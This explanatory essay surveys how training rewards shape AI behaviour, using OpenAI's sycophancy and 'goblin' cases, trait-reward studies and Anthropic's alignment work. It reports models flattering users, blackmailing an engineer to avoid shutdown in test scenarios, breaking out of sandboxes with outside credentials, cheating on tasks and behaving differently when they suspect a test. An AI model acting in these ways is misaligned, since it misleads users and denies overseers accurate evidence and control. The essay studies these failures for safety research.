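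A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main reward gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings give the candid answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. If the ratings make up 20% of the total reward, the candid answer scores higher, 0.74 to 0.66. If they make up 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68. Two changes that each moved 20% of the weight towards pleasing users would look harmless when tested separately but reverse the ranking when combined.

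People who press these buttons are poorly placed to rate advice, because they judge an answer before they know how the advice turns out. A user told that a bad business plan is brilliant may press thumbs-up months before the plan fails. OpenAI's first explanation, quoted in a post on its community forum under the title *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

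Before OpenAI released the update, its automated tests of behaviour generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. But OpenAI judges such trials partly by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The trial therefore measured something close to what training had just rewarded, and would probably have looked good whether or not the model had improved. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a launch tracked sycophancy, although the company's published guidelines discourage it and its staff had discussed the risk.

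The only warning came from OpenAI's expert testers, who had spent time talking to the model. Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but they did not specifically report sycophancy. OpenAI had to weigh these vague concerns against good metrics, and it launched the model because users in the trial had liked it. It later called this "the wrong call" and said that it would block launches on the basis of such judgements even when the metrics are good.

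OpenAI lacked knowledge of the model's behaviour. Testing it on questions that flattery and honesty would answer differently would probably have exposed the problem, and tools for inspecting preference data might have shown in advance that users were rewarding agreement. Even with a probe of the model's internals, someone would still have had to think of looking for sycophancy.

### Tracing a habit to its reward

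OpenAI took months to solve a stranger case. After it launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include them in a check of the model's verbal habits. They found that ChatGPT was using the word "goblin" 175% more often than before the launch and "gremlin" 52% more often. This did not seem very alarming, but mentions of such creatures increased again with GPT-5.4.

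OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the search for the cause of the goblin mentions. ChatGPT users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, which told the model to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. Nerdy answers were only 2.5% of all answers but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per answer as the rest. This suggested that the training for that personality was the cause.

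The team then took answers from reinforcement training and compared those that mentioned goblins or gremlins with other answers to the same task. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it gave higher scores to the answers with creatures in 76.2% of the datasets. This link between reward and creature mentions is the covariance from the Price equation, and the designers could have calculated it before training if they had thought to check for such words.

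The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but the habit spread beyond them. Mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the instructions. If they quadrupled from 1% to 4% of Nerdy answers, for example, they might also have quadrupled from 0.01% to 0.04% of the others. OpenAI also reuses answers from its models as examples for later ones to imitate, which gave the habit a second way to spread. The examples for GPT-5.5 contained many goblins and gremlins, and the team went on to identify raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as further verbal tics. (Most of the frogs were legitimate.)

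OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the team found the cause. It never had a Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4, and OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding tool to suppress these mentions.

The post doesn't describe a training run without the suspect reward, so the case against that reward is based on the scores and on how the habit grew during training. The case is still fairly convincing, and the team made it using only outputs and scores. However, using the word "goblin" is about the easiest habit to investigate because anyone can search for it, while a keyword search would not have found the sycophancy in GPT-4o.

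### Rewarding good traits

These two failures began with rewards for style or approval. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, June 2026) describes in full OpenAI's training on traits such as truthfulness and fairness. It is the most thorough evidence so far that rewarding good behaviour directly can work without anyone examining a model's internals.

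The 15 traits the researchers chose also included caution about serious risks and openness to correction. A language model then wrote realistic conversations that tested these traits in 12 subjects, such as health, law and engineering, and wrote criteria for a good answer to each. In one example, a user asks whether a medical study that the model cited earlier really exists. A good answer must clearly withdraw the claim and not invent another citation.

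The researchers replaced 5% of the usual reinforcement training with these conversations. They compared the resulting model with one that had the same starting point and amount of computation but only the usual training. They also trained three variants to find out where the improvement came from.

| What replaced 5% of the usual training | Compared with the usual training |
|---|---|
| Conversations on all subjects, with rewards for good traits | Better on 44 of 53 tests, with an average gain of 9.1 points |
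| The same without health and science | Still better on health and mental health |
| Health conversations only, with rewards for good traits | Better on 17 of 19 tests outside health, with an average gain of 11.3 points |
| Conversations on all subjects, with rewards for general helpfulness | No significant gain on any of ten tests |

In the last row, the designers used the same conversations but rewarded the model for being helpful and following instructions, and the benefit disappeared. Rewarding good traits produced significant gains on seven of the same ten tests. The improvement therefore came from what the designers rewarded and not just from more varied conversations.

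Other results are less decisive. After a correction for the number of comparisons, 30 of the 53 differences were clear improvements and three were clear losses. The health-only model's score on a test of cheating at impossible programming tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400, a large gain that still leaves a lot of room for cheating. The reported margins of error cover variation between test samples but not between training runs, so chance in training may explain some of the smaller differences. It is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because several separately trained models improved.

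The trait-trained model also changed less when prompted or trained to behave badly. When a prompt told the models to give bad medical advice, the ordinary model's average score on five health tests fell by 0.25 and the trait-trained model's by 0.12. Further training on bad medical advice did much less damage to the trait-trained model's behaviour outside medicine than to a comparison model's. But that comparison model had received no reinforcement training, so ordinary reinforcement training might have given the same protection.

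To get these results, the designers had to know what good answers look like and describe them in criteria that a grader could apply. They did not have to know how the model represents honesty, which Jagadeesh and colleagues list as a question for future research. However, an average gain over 53 tests is only moderately reassuring for a team that must vouch for a model. Scores on different alignment tests had an average correlation of only about 0.1 across OpenAI's models, so a good result on one test does little to predict the result on another.

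### Teaching reasons instead of answers

Anthropic's best-documented success began with a problem in its Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) considers three explanations. The rewards for good behaviour might have accidentally encouraged blackmail, other training might have generalised badly, or the safety training might have left a gap that the model filled with what it had learned from text, including science fiction about dangerous AI.

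They concluded that the misbehaviour came largely from a gap between the safety training and the scenarios. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of ordinary chat, while in the scenarios the model acted on its own with tools. One piece of evidence was that misbehaviour fell during further reinforcement training even when they changed nothing else. But that training used only tasks aimed at harmlessness, so the drop is weak evidence about whether training for other abilities had contributed.

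The researchers tried to correct the problem by training Claude Sonnet 4 on cases like the test. They generated thousands of scenarios in which an AI could reach its goal by acting unethically, and trained the model to imitate responses that declined to do so. They then measured how often it misbehaved in three kinds of test scenario, involving blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime.

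| Further training | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, good actions | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, good actions with ethical reasoning | 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |
| The same advice without the final revision | about 3 million | 19% |

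Showing the model examples of good actions helped surprisingly little. Choosing the examples with Anthropic's reward model worked even worse, because its scores were a poor guide to how an AI should behave in such situations. Responses that explained why an action was wrong helped much more.

The advice data matched the best of these results with about 1/28 as much text, even though it looked quite different from the test. In the advice conversations, a user rather than the model is tempted to break a rule, and the model gives thoughtful advice. Claude drafted each answer and then revised it to fit Anthropic's constitution, a statement of how Claude should behave and why. Most of the benefit depended on that revision.

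The decisive comparison was a separate automated audit of many other kinds of misbehaviour. Training on the test-like scenarios did not reduce misbehaviour in this audit, whereas the model trained on advice did best of those compared. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on test-like cases is risky because it removes the misbehaviour that would have alerted the trainers but leaves most of the underlying problem.

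Anthropic had already done this to two released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. Neel Nanda says in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, that Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% for misalignment because it recognised the tests, which is another reason to distrust its results.

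Most of these experiments used imitation instead of rewards, so they are less direct evidence about reinforcement training. Kutasov and colleagues say they have used the same prompts with rewards and seen similar effects. In one experiment, they varied the reinforcement training by adding descriptions of tools the model didn't need and more varied background instructions, while leaving users' requests unchanged. Behaviour in the test scenarios improved somewhat faster.

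They also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs, which cut the rate of blackmail in one experiment from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment, the benefits of training on the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement training. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes research in which Tice and colleagues found that documents about misaligned AI made models behave worse, and that documents about aligned AI might make them behave better.

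The researchers do not fully understand why several of these methods work. They developed them by forming a hypothesis about what the model had learned, changing the data and testing the result on something they had not trained the model for. They do not claim that this approach would stop a model from learning to cheat in tasks whose rewards encourage cheating.

### When good behaviour stays narrow

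Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

Lindsey's remark is compatible with the results in *Teaching Claude Why*, which also include some narrow effects. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, and even Claude Opus 4.5 gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what "you" believe. The advice data was the best of many datasets that the researchers tried, so its success shows that broad generalisation is possible, while Lindsey's remark is about how often developers get it. Designers can't yet predict which datasets will generalise broadly, so they have to test them.

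Lindsey's team used to aim mainly at a full understanding of how networks work. In response to such problems, it now concentrates on research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misbehaviour that a model doesn't put into words and finding its cause. Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a similar change a year earlier, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

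Part of the urgency is that trainers may be losing their most convenient source of evidence, the reasoning that models write before they answer. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic has also investigated real incidents, including four in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Such investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted, which its behaviour alone may not reveal.

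### Models that suspect a test

The 5.2 models show why good test results may no longer be enough to predict how a model will behave in real use. Anthropic ran Mythos 5.2 through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to keep a model away from other systems, and most of the tasks were impossible without escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. But the 5.2 models also voiced, more often than any other recent Claude model, a suspicion that they were being tested, and Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

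Anthropic therefore looked at the model's internal activity as well as its words. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the method from the system card, the safety report that accompanies a release. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal readings connected the model's awareness of a test to a specific choice it made. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

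This is a real use of interpretability by a team that has to vouch for a model. However, cheema objects that the card gives almost no indication of how recognising tests changed the model's behaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of transcripts, none of them among the 43% in which it recognised a test. If the tests it recognised were no more tempting than the others, it would have misbehaved in 1/57 of transcripts, or about 1.8%, had it recognised none. If it would otherwise have misbehaved in every test it recognised, the rate would be 44%.

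An outside experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can greatly change its behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that one sentence telling Fable 5.2 that it was in a benchmark of agent behaviour cut its rate of cheating on a single artificial task from 34% to 7%. (Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, with stricter safeguards.) The same sentence barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. The author did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

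OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports an effect in the opposite direction. Models with high rates of *metagaming*, OpenAI's term for reasoning about how they will be graded or rewarded, respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers cases where the model does this in its written reasoning. The difference may be partly due to what a model thinks a test is measuring. For instance, a model that sees a blocked path as a puzzle may think the tester wants it to get through. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests remained useful for comparing models.

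Measurements on o3's checkpoints suggest that reinforcement training may encourage this kind of reasoning. OpenAI now tracks signs of misalignment across training steps and uses them to decide whether to continue or change a run. This gives its trainers a chance to act before a model is finished, which the teams behind GPT-4o's sycophancy and the goblins failed to do.

### Companies as judges of their own work

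The two studies of deliberate training are much stronger evidence than the post-mortems and system cards because they include comparison runs. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether GPT-4o would have become sycophantic without the thumbs reward, since the same update changed other things and OpenAI offered only an early assessment. A system card compares a new model with older ones that differ in size, data and rewards. Readers therefore can't tell which change in training caused sandbox escapes to fall from 39% to 3.1%, or how much of the fall came from the model getting better at recognising tests.

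Companies also choose what to publish. Users had noticed both the flattery and the goblins before OpenAI explained them, and a company can't explain a habit that nobody has noticed. Developers use their own models in training too. Claude wrote and revised the advice that made Claude behave better, so a blind spot in its idea of good conduct could pass into the training data without any test revealing it. In another project, Anthropic had Claude train models by itself to improve their scores on public benchmarks for deception, sycophancy and other failures. The test-like scenarios in *Teaching Claude Why* suggest that such scores can hide problems.

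Admissions that make a company look worse deserve more trust than reassuring results, because the company has less reason to invent them. In its *System Card* (2026) for the Claude 5.1 models, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. OpenAI states in the GPT-6 Astra card that not observing failures does not establish that a model is reliable. Mowshowitz reports in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, has since resigned and said that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough". His criticism concerns the companies' conduct and is not evidence that the reports' figures are wrong.

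Outside testers can reduce the problem. The UK AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design tested the model behind Fable and Mythos 5.2 before its release. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Dario Amodei wants to go further and give independent evaluators employee-level access. They could then see the rewards and early checkpoints as well as the finished model, and ask for comparison runs that a company has no commercial reason to pay for.
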